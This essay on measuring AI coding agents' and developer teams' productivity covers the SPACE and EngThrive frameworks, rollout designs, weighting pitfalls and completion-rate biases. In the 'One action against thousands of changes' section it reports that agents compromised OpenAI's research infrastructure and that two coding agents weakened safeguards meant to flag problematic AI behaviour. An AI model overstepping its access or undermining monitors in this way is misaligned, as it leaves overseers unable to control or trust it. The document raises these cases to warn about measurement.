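Houck and colleagues' example, like the one in the SPACE paper, comes from the pandemic. In the first two months of compulsory remote work in 2020, pull requests per developer at Microsoft rose by more than 20% and the company's share price rose by over 15%, while 78% of developers reported feeling burned out. Houck and colleagues give no burnout figure from before the pandemic, so we can't tell how much of the burnout was new. Much of it may also have come from the pandemic rather than from remote work. Still, the burnout was a good reason not to treat the extra pull requests as a success.

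Gains in one dimension often come with losses in another. Mohamed and colleagues cite a survey of 70 large companies using AI for programming, in which companies that reported larger gains in speed tended to report worse code quality (a correlation of −0.45).

The verdict under the rule can depend on how long a company measures. During the burnout crisis, one Microsoft organization gave all its developers two unplanned days off. They completed fewer pull requests that week, but they made up the difference within 14 days, and the relief from burnout lasted 14 weeks. An agent could show the opposite pattern, with output rising in the first month and incidents following.

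A company shouldn't apply the rule too literally. Suppose an agent speeds up delivery and has no effect on ease, quality or thriving. Because of random variation, each of those three measures still has about an even chance of coming out slightly worse than before. If they vary independently, the chance that none gets worse is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so the company would reject about seven out of eight such agents. It should decide before the trial how large a decline would matter, for example a fall of five percentage points in satisfaction.

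### How strong Microsoft's evidence is

Most of the evidence for EngThrive comes from Microsoft's own telemetry and surveys, and Houck and colleagues say a full account of the methods is beyond the scope of their paper, so outsiders can't check many of the figures.

The most detailed case is an effort by Microsoft's CoreAI organization in late 2025 to give thousands of developers more focus time. Within eight weeks, focus time rose by 2.1 hours per developer per week, twice the increase in a control group, and Bad Developer Days fell by 25%. Pull requests rose by 13%, about four times the increase in the control group. Houck and colleagues don't explain how Microsoft chose the control group. Too little focus time also counts toward a Bad Developer Day, so adding focus time automatically reduces the number of bad days. Houck and colleagues attribute about half of the reduction to this effect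 and suggest that teams used the rest of their extra capacity to fix old problems in the code.

The paper also equates the 13% increase with the output of about 350 additional developers, which goes against its own warning that more pull requests don't necessarily mean more value.

The evidence about agents is thinner. A Microsoft organization of 3,000 developers adopted Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product that helps manage faults in live services. The organization's Incident Mitigation Time improved 2.4 times faster than the whole company's. Houck and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment. The organization may have adopted the agent because its incidents were taking unusually long to mitigate, in which case it had more room to improve.

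Houck and colleagues at Microsoft take the unusual approach of trying to choose measures that lead to good results even when people game them. One organization of about 4,000 developers gave new hires a trivial first pull request, such as fixing a typo. The time to a first pull request improved by 30%, as expected, but the new hires also completed 23% more pull requests over their first year than a control group. In interviews, they said the first pull request had made them set up their tools and learn how the team worked.

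In LeadDev's *Is Microsoft's EngThrive framework immune to Goodhart's Law?* (2026), Houck makes a similar argument about splitting work into many small pull requests, which are easier to review and test. This argument is less convincing for agents. A new hire learns something from a trivial pull request, but an agent can produce hundreds without anyone learning from them, and people still have to review them.

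David Manheim, a researcher who studies how metrics fail, told LeadDev that people can game any group of metrics, just as they can game a single one. He thinks EngThrive reduces this risk because Microsoft uses it to learn about teams and doesn't tie it to individual performance. If a company linked the same measures to bonuses, employees would have much more reason to game them.

### A staggered rollout to 200 developers

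SPACE describes what to measure, and EngThrive adds a way to collect it, but neither provides an estimate of what would have happened without the agent. Synthetic controls and within-person comparisons can produce that estimate from old logs, but they can't recover survey answers that nobody collected. A company can get the estimate for both telemetry and surveys by introducing an agent in stages.

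Suppose a company has 200 developers in 20 teams of ten. They already use synchronous agents, and the company is deciding whether to add an asynchronous one. It picks ten teams at random to start in January, and the other ten start in April. It assigns whole teams because otherwise developers without the agent would still have to review pull requests from their teammates' agents. Promising the second group access in April may make them more willing to wait, which matters because METR found that many developers now refuse to work without AI.

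The company chooses one metric for each SPACE dimension. It collects logs for October to December and January to March, and surveys everyone at the end of each period. For each metric, the estimated effect is:

Effect = (early teams' change) − (late teams' change)

The results below are invented.

| Dimension | Metric | Early teams | Late teams | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Developers satisfied with their work | 60% → 66% | 61% → 60% | +7 points |
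| Performance | Deployments that need an urgent fix | 8% → 11% | 8% → 8% | +3 points (worse) |
| Activity | Merged pull requests per developer per week | 3.0 → 3.9 | 3.0 → 3.3 | +0.6 |
| Communication | Developers with enough time to review carefully | 60% → 36% | 58% → 56% | −22 points |
| Efficiency | Median time from issue to release | 10 days → 10 days | 10 days → 10 days | None |

The benchmark pass rate would favor buying the agent. Suppose it passes 80% of the tasks and its closest rival passes 70%. That is a reason to try this agent first, but the company knew both numbers before January, and nothing that happened in its teams could change them.

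The agent would also look good on the activity count. The early teams merged 30% more pull requests than before, but some of this increase would have happened anyway, because the late teams went from 3.0 to 3.3 pull requests without the agent. The early teams merged 3.9, about 18% more than the 3.3 the company would have expected. A company that looked no further would probably give everyone the agent and expect faster delivery.

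The full set of metrics leads to a different decision. Developers merge more pull requests, but features take as long as before to reach customers, and far fewer people have time to review carefully. Under the "Do No Harm" rule, the 18% doesn't count as an improvement. The company can then use its logs to find out which steps take the most time. If pull requests now wait twice as long for a first review, and the waits are longest in the teams that complain most, review is probably the bottleneck.

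The company could keep the agent and test a limit on how many of its pull requests can be open at once. In April, it could apply the limit to five of the late teams, chosen at random, and let the other five use the agent freely. If developers on the limited teams still have time to review, the limit probably works. With so few teams, though, only a large difference between the groups would be convincing.

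Some of the results in the table are also much less certain than others. If all 200 developers answer both surveys, the 95% interval for the drop in reviewing time runs from about 3 to 41 points. The interval for satisfaction runs from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 26, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance. If each group makes 600 deployments per quarter, the interval for the effect on urgent fixes runs from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 7.5. These intervals are rough because teammates tend to give similar answers, which makes the true intervals wider, while surveying the same people twice makes them narrower.

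Measuring more dimensions doesn't solve this problem, and it raises the chance of a false alarm. If the agent had no effect and the company tested each of the five metrics at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, assuming the metrics varied independently. The company should therefore name its most important metrics beforehand and treat a surprising result in any other metric as something to check in the next stage of the rollout.

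### Why a single SPACE score is unsafe

Managers who receive five results may want to combine them into one. Kaul, Nhu and colleagues (2024), in *SPACEX*, propose a way to do this using data from about 100 open-source projects. They first convert each metric into a standardized score:

Z = (X − μ) / σ

X is the value of the metric, μ is its average and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how much it varies. A score of 1 means one standard deviation above average for any metric, so pull requests and survey answers are on the same scale. The overall score is a weighted sum of the five dimensions. Kaul and colleagues concede that choosing the weights is difficult because companies have different priorities.

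The choice of weights can decide which agent scores higher. Suppose a company tries two agents and calculates the standardized change in each dimension, with positive numbers for improvements.

| | Satisfaction | Performance | Activity | Communication | Efficiency | Equal weights | Activity counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
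| Agent Y | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

With equal weights, Y scores higher than X, 0.16 to 0.14. If the company doubles the weight on activity, adding it twice and dividing by six, X scores higher, 0.27 to 0.17.

Even a much smaller adjustment would change the winner. If activity has a weight of w and the other four dimensions each have a weight of 1, X's total is 0.9w − 0.2 and Y's is 0.2w + 0.6. The totals are equal when w is 8/7, or about 1.14, so X wins if activity gets just 15% more weight than each of the other dimensions. Few managers could explain why the weight should be 1 rather than 1.15.

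The average also hides the fact that Agent X makes performance and collaboration worse, because a large increase in activity offsets both. The "Do No Harm" rule would reject X whatever the weights, while Y passes because none of its scores is negative.

Standardizing the metrics introduces another arbitrary choice, which is the group of teams used to calculate σ. If the company uses a more varied group and σ for activity doubles, X's activity score falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and Y's from 0.2 to 0.1, although nobody's work has changed. Y then has the higher overall score even if activity gets double weight.

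If one agent were at least as good as the other in every dimension and better in at least one, it would score higher with any set of positive weights, but the company could see that it was better without calculating a score.

A single score can also make poor data look more reliable than it is. Kaul and colleagues couldn't survey thousands of developers, so they inferred satisfaction from the tone of commit messages, using a language model trained on tweets. They note that such a model may treat "killing a program", a routine task, as a sign of unhappiness. They also found that developers with a larger share of negative messages made more commits. Someone who saw only the combined score wouldn't know that a fifth of it might be based on evidence like this.

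Companies can still prioritize some dimensions. Chandra Maddila, another of SPACE's authors, said at the 2026 panel that they can "rebalance the rubric" as their needs change, for instance by paying more attention to well-being and less to activity. They should do this before they see the results. Otherwise, they could choose priorities that favor the agent they already wanted. Some organizations also group several metrics without averaging them, so that every result stays visible and nobody can take credit for raising one without answering for the others.

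### What researchers and companies measure now

Mohamed and colleagues' review found that few studies of AI assistants measure more than three SPACE dimensions. One of the most complete, an experiment with 24 participants, compared web search, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT and found that the AI tools improved all five dimensions. But the review classifies the experiment's communication measure as collaboration between a person and the AI, so the experiment didn't test whether colleagues worked better together.

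In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers and industry reports published since 2023. They found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, but the typical study of productivity used only five. Of the 27 studies that explicitly examined productivity, five used SPACE and three used another framework. Those 27 mostly measured time, output and code. Well-being appeared only when the reviewers widened their search to studies of related outcomes.

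Studies that seem to measure the same thing may not be comparable. Some researchers timed how long tasks took, while others asked developers to rate their speed or estimate a percentage. Two studies might agree that developers became faster, but a reader couldn't tell which found the larger effect. Some survey questions also give developers no clear way to report harm. A developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may have noticed no change or may have become slower.

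The source of the data seems to affect the conclusion. Wittig and colleagues classified 71% of perception-based results as positive, compared with 55% of results based on objective measures. Developers judge their own speed poorly, which could explain some of the difference. The two groups of results also come from different studies and measure different things, and Wittig and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory. A company that collects both kinds of data from the same teams can check whether the two also disagree for those teams.

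Researchers have paid even less attention to other explanations for their results. Across the 27 productivity studies, Wittig and colleagues found 44 factors that might have influenced the results, such as a developer's experience or the difficulty of the task. METR's early-2025 trial discussed 21 of them. The typical study discussed one, and 12 discussed none. A study could therefore cover all five SPACE dimensions and still provide little evidence of what the AI caused.

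*AI-Era Software Developer Productivity and Performance Metrics* (Luo and Guo, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which practitioners had only moderate confidence that current metrics reflect performance when developers use AI. Many said their organizations relied on measures of volume that are easy to collect. A large majority preferred to judge productivity with a portfolio of metrics, which would be harder to game and would keep the trade-offs between speed, quality and impact visible.

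Respondents also wanted metrics for how effectively people use AI, how complex their tasks are, and how much work goes into checking and integrating code. Companies could collect some of this data from review logs and surveys. Time saved was also a popular choice, but developers' own estimates of it are unreliable.

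## Where team metrics fail for autonomous agents

An evaluation like the staggered rollout measures how well teams work once they have an agent. A company may also want to know how well the agent works alone, for example before letting it merge changes that nobody has reviewed. Only some of SPACE's metrics still make sense when the company scores the agent as if it were another developer, because the framework's five dimensions were designed for people.

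### An agent in the developer's place

| Dimension | Evaluating a team that uses agents | Evaluating an agent as if it were a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and well-being | How developers feel about their work | No established equivalent |
| Performance | Reliability and use of the team's software | Reliability of the agent's changes, with shared credit |
| Activity | Useful alongside other metrics | Output that takes almost no effort |
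| Communication and collaboration | How well colleagues share knowledge and review code | Messages that may pass only between agents |
| Efficiency and flow | Developers' uninterrupted time | Running time and human interventions |

Companies ask developers about satisfaction partly because unhappy people burn out or leave. A language model will fill in the same questionnaire, but nobody has established that its answers measure anything comparable, and a differently worded prompt could change them. A company can ask the agent's supervisors how they feel, but then it is evaluating the team rather than the agent.

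Performance is the SPACE dimension that carries over best to agents, since a company can check whether code works without knowing who wrote it. Activity carries over worst, because one developer with a swarm of agents can produce an extraordinary number of pull requests, as Chandra Maddila pointed out at the 2026 panel of SPACE's authors, according to Engineering Enablement. The count is then almost useless for judging their quality or effect. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but that doesn't mean the researcher's productivity rose by as much.

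Collaboration metrics are based on the assumption that people learn something when they talk to each other. One Microsoft developer quoted in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* uses agents that plan, write code and review each other's work. If two agents exchange 200 messages about a change, a log will show a lot of discussion even though no colleague has learned anything from it. Agents built on the same model may also miss the same faults. Teams can test for this by planting faults, as they can with human reviewers.

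Less conversation between people can be a good sign. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes a fall in posts to an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help. One team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting and now spends the time improving its systems.

Agents don't lose concentration when interrupted, so the nearest equivalents to flow are how long they run and how often a person has to step in. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). An agent may run for a long time because its task is difficult or because it is stuck, and its supervisor may rarely step in because it needs no help or because the supervisor has stopped checking.

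### Shared credit and changing models

A human developer's results also depend on tools, colleagues and luck with assignments, but the company is still evaluating one person. An agent's results come from a model, the software around it and the people who give it instructions. *To Boldly Go* gives the example of an agent whose team has rewritten its instructions and tests so many times over a year that it is no longer the system they installed. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users use skills, which let people share instructions for complex workflows. Two companies could therefore buy the same product and end up with very different agents.

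Suppose an agent completes 40% of a company's test tasks. A new model alone would raise this to 50%, and so would better instructions alone, but the two together raise it to 75%. Each accounts for 10 points of the 35-point gain by itself. The other 15 appear only when the company uses both, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. The company can still keep the combination, but it shouldn't expect 75% from another team that gets the new model without the instructions.

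The parts also change more often than most companies run surveys. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures researchers' use of agents by what it would cost at public prices for running the models. If use doubles every month, the last month of a quarter accounts for 57% of the quarter's total. A developer who answers a question about the past three months may be averaging over several models and a fourfold increase in use.

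Few companies are changing as quickly as OpenAI, but any company can record the model version and settings with every task and ask developers a few questions soon after a major change, instead of waiting for the next quarterly survey. Outcome measures may stay stable as AI changes how people work, as Houck and colleagues argue, but outcome data accumulates too slowly for companies to use it to judge each new model.

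### One action against thousands of changes

On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. Containers isolate running programs from other systems. According to the company's September report, the restored service had significant restrictions, and teams had to reorganize their work around them. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The compromised systems did not serve customers, but OpenAI's researchers depended on them for their daily work.

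A company that judged its agents by the number of experiments could easily have missed the damage. The same report shows that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, the month after the discovery. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, so the record wasn't due to agents alone.

A failure rate would register such an incident but give it far too little weight. DORA's change fail rate, for example, counts a deployment that breaks one button the same as a deployment that takes down a whole service. For agents with access to important systems, a company also needs to estimate how much a failure would cost:

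Expected net value per change = s − pL

Here s is the average saving from a merged change, p is the probability that the change causes a disaster, and L is the loss if it does. Suppose an agent saves $100 per change, but one change in 20,000 causes an outage that costs $3 million. The expected loss, pL, is $150 per change, so the company loses an average of $50 on each one.

A trial would probably not reveal this. If the company merges 5,000 of the agent's changes, the chance that none causes an outage is (1 − 1/20,000)^5,000, or about 78%. The company would then see $500,000 in savings and no outages. When n independent changes cause no outage, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the outage rate is roughly 3/n, so after 5,000 safe changes the true rate could still be as high as one in about 1,700.

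Near misses provide more data. Anthropic has a system that checks its agents' actions in advance and can block them. In August 2026, it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is over 20,000 blocked actions in a month, enough to show which kinds of task lead to trouble. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which go to human reviewers.

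A block doesn't prove that the action would have caused harm, and a count of blocked actions excludes anything the monitor missed. Agents can also interfere with the monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A fall in blocked actions is therefore a good sign only if the monitor still works. Limiting what an agent can access is often more practical than estimating p, because it reduces L.

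### Four measures for delegated work

For ordinary tasks, a company can replace most of the developer metrics with four measures:

Unaided completion rate = tasks completed acceptably without intervention ÷ tasks delegated

Human minutes per accepted change = all human time spent on delegated tasks ÷ changes accepted

Total cost per accepted change = (agent cost + cost of human time) ÷ changes accepted

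Reversal rate = accepted changes that someone undoes or repairs within 90 days ÷ changes accepted at least 90 days ago

These measures cover the company's own tasks and the people who supervise them, which a benchmark pass rate does not. The time and cost measures should include failed tasks. If a developer spends 30 minutes on each of two tasks and the agent completes only one, the accepted change took an hour of human time. The total should also include writing the task description, answering the agent's questions and reviewing the result, plus a share of the time spent maintaining the agent's instructions.

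Suppose a company randomly assigns 200 similar tasks to two agents, 100 to each, and values human time at $100 an hour.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed unaided | 60 | 45 |
| Changes accepted, including those that needed help | 80 | 75 |
| Human time | 40 hours | 50 hours |
| Agent cost | $1,600 | $1,000 |
| Changes reversed within 90 days | 12 | 3 |
| **Unaided completion rate** | 60% | 45% |
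| **Human minutes per accepted change** | 30 | 40 |
| **Total cost per accepted change** | $70 | $80 |
| **Reversal rate** | 15% | 4% |

Agent A is better on the first three measures, so a company that decided after a month would probably choose it. But B is the better choice, with 72 lasting changes to A's 68. If repairing each reversed change costs $300, A's total cost rises to $9,200, or $135 per lasting change, while B's rises to $6,900, or $96. Even if repairs were free, the two agents would cost almost the same per lasting change, $82 for A and $83 for B.

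The measures also need clear definitions. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed unaided, 40 don't, and 20 have unclear outcomes, leaving out those 20 gives a completion rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. A company could report that range or have people check a sample of the unclear cases.

An intervention isn't always a sign of failure. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Counting that question as an intervention would penalize the agent for stopping at a sensible point. The company should count requests for approval separately from corrections and rescues, especially if it uses the completion rate as a target.

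Human time has a similar weakness. Developers can reduce their time most easily by approving changes without reading them, so a company should always report human time with the reversal rate. *To Boldly Go* uses the term "hollow orchestrator" for a developer who still approves an agent's work but can no longer follow it. Such a developer could spend the fewest minutes per accepted change in the company.

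### Tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026) reports completion rates for tasks delegated to agents in the company's research organization, grouped by how long a person would need to do them. For tasks of two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

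The results varied widely by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A company that looked only at the overall success rate might give an agent too much freedom with one kind of work and too little with another.

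At list prices, which OpenAI doesn't pay for its own models, OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day, up 62% from September. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000 a day, up 105%. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said the increase could come from more activity, more expensive models, or changes in how the models and the software around them behave. The figures can't be converted into a cost per completed task because they include work that failed and work that needed help.

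In OpenAI's September analysis, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. An AI system judged whether tasks succeeded, and the analysis excluded those with uncertain outcomes. The November comparison used an updated method, so the two reports' rates aren't directly comparable.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, though the choice was hypothetical. In interviews, researchers complained about "AI slop" and agents' poor research judgment. The high valuation and the complaints could both be accurate if agents are excellent at routine work. Neither the completion rate nor the spending would have revealed the complaints.

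Higher completion rates don't necessarily speed up research by the same amount. In its September report, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Demirer and colleagues found the same limit between commits and releases.

### How delegation choices bias the rate

A completion rate depends on which tasks people delegate as well as on how good the agent is. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assigned between March and October, so better agents may not explain all of the rise from 23% to 46%.

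OpenAI's results by type of work show how large this effect could be. Suppose researchers delegated only the two kinds of task above, and the agents never improved. If all the tasks involved serving code, the completion rate would be 25%. If researchers then switched 39% of their delegated tasks to monitoring training runs, the rate would rise to 46%. OpenAI's real mix of tasks is much more varied, and better models probably explain part of the actual increase. But a company can't tell how much better models contributed without knowing how the mix changed.

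Completion rates can also understate how much agents have improved. As agents improve, people trust them with harder tasks, so the rate may stay flat or even fall. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Grouping tasks by duration, as OpenAI does, only partly solves this problem. A three-hour task may consist of repetitive edits or a search for an obscure bug, and developers learn which kind to do themselves.

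A company can correct for changes in the mix by holding it constant:

Adjusted rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Each r is the completion rate for one type of task, and each w is that type's share of the work in a chosen starting month. Suppose that in March, 20% of delegated tasks are monitoring and 80% are new code, and the agent completes 50% of the monitoring tasks and 15% of the coding tasks. The overall rate is 22%. By October, those rates have risen to 60% and 20%, and monitoring makes up 65% of tasks, so the overall rate is 46%. With March's mix of tasks, October's overall rate would be 28%. The agent has improved, but most of the increase comes from delegating different work.

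This correction doesn't help if people delegate only the easiest tasks of each type. It also leaves out the tasks they never delegate. If OpenAI's researchers gave agents 30% of their two-to-four-hour tasks, a 46% completion rate would mean agents completed about 14% of all such tasks unaided.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of a company's AI research and development that AI performs. Anthropic built its index from a list of work, sampling about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorting them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated it was.

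On this index, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised, so the 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%. The index weights tasks by how much human working time they take, so many trivial tasks don't dominate it. Researchers' choices about what to delegate affect it less, because it also covers the work they do themselves. But Claude rates its own role, and an index based on July's tasks may miss kinds of work that began later.

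A company can remove the bias most reliably by choosing the tasks at random. It could give the agent every twentieth suitable task from its backlog, whether or not a developer would have done so. This would waste some time on tasks the agent can't do, but it would show how the agent performs on the company's work as a whole. The company would need to exclude tasks where a failure could do serious damage, and say so.

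### Keeping five dimensions or adding more

SPACE's six creators met in person for the first time at the 2026 panel and agreed that the five dimensions had held up well. Margaret-Anne Storey added that each dimension covers a huge concept and may now need closer study of its own. The group would keep the framework but give more attention to four concerns within it.

The most consistent answer was trust, which had been there from the start under a different label. A useful trust measure would compare developers' confidence in an agent with its results. OpenAI's agents performed differently on monitoring code and serving code, so a developer who trusted them equally with both would be wrong about at least one.

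The second concern is "cognitive and intent debt". A team accumulates cognitive debt when it loses its shared understanding of its code, and intent debt when nobody records the goals and reasons behind the code. The paper also proposes looking for deskilling and addiction-like use of AI, which it would place under well-being.

In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen and colleagues argue that frameworks such as SPACE date from a time when developers' tools were more predictable and had little effect on how much people relied on them. They think these frameworks miss factors including self-sufficiency, technical expertise and ownership. Self-sufficiency is a developer's ability to make progress without searching for answers or asking colleagues. Technical expertise concerns what developers learn over the years, and one manager at BNY Mellon worried that new team members would simply accept code that worked.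 Ownership includes knowing the code well enough to repair it. One developer explained that the person who wrote most of a program knows where to look when it fails.

Chen and colleagues' survey of 2,989 engineers is as much an argument for SPACE's basic principle of measuring several things as a criticism of the framework. Although 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, about 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied despite saving no more than half an hour, while over 100 saved more than two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied. The evidence for the missing factors comes from the 11 interviews, which can show that a factor matters to some developers but not how much it affects a company's results.

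The two positions overlap. Deskilling is a loss of technical expertise, and developers who no longer understand their code have lost much of what Chen and colleagues mean by ownership. Self-sufficiency, however, has no direct counterpart among the panel's additions, and it may conflict with collaboration.

Companies can avoid most of this dispute and keep their baseline by adding specific questions to the existing dimensions. Chen and colleagues suggest asking which questions developers still take to their teammates, and whether they still deeply understand code that AI helped write. But both sets of additions concern people who work with agents, so they make SPACE better for evaluating a team. A company would still need completion, cost and reversal rates to evaluate the agent.

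### Work that speed measures miss

*To Boldly Go* surveyed developers in August 2026, and they described benefits that fit poorly into any of these measures. One developer used AI to write a script that updates web pages. The script took an hour to write and made updates that would have taken 80 hours by hand. Without AI, writing it would have taken about 30 hours, which the developer couldn't have justified, and nobody would have made the updates by hand either.

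A company could claim that AI made this work 30 times as fast or saved 79 hours, but both figures have the same flaw as the speedup in METR's website example. Without AI, the developer would have spent no time on the updates, so the company spent an extra hour. In return, it got updated pages, whose value depends on whether anyone needed them.

The paper compares judging agents by speed to judging electricity by how much faster it ran a factory designed for steam. When factories first replaced steam engines with electric motors but kept the old layout, productivity barely rose for decades. The gains came after people reorganized the work. A company that times agents only on familiar tasks may likewise underestimate what they will eventually be worth. But the analogy doesn't show that similar gains are coming, because agents that never deliver them would produce the same early results.

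The new work of directing agents and checking their output may be valuable, but it can also be overhead, since it exists only because the company uses agents. The survey may also overrepresent success stories, since only 8.9% of the 4,000 developers invited responded.

A company could learn more by asking, for every delegated task, whether somebody would have done it now, later or never without the agent. After three months, it could check whether anyone had used the results of the tasks marked "never". Developers might guess wrong, but they would be answering about one recent task instead of a whole year.

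Some of the benefit does not appear in accepted changes. One developer now tests three or four approaches before choosing one, instead of committing to the first plausible idea. If each approach takes 20 minutes of the developer's time, testing four takes 80 minutes and produces one accepted change, so human minutes per accepted change would be four times as high as if the developer had kept the first approach. The extra hour was worthwhile if the first approach would have needed a rewrite six months later, but a 90-day reversal rate would not show that benefit.
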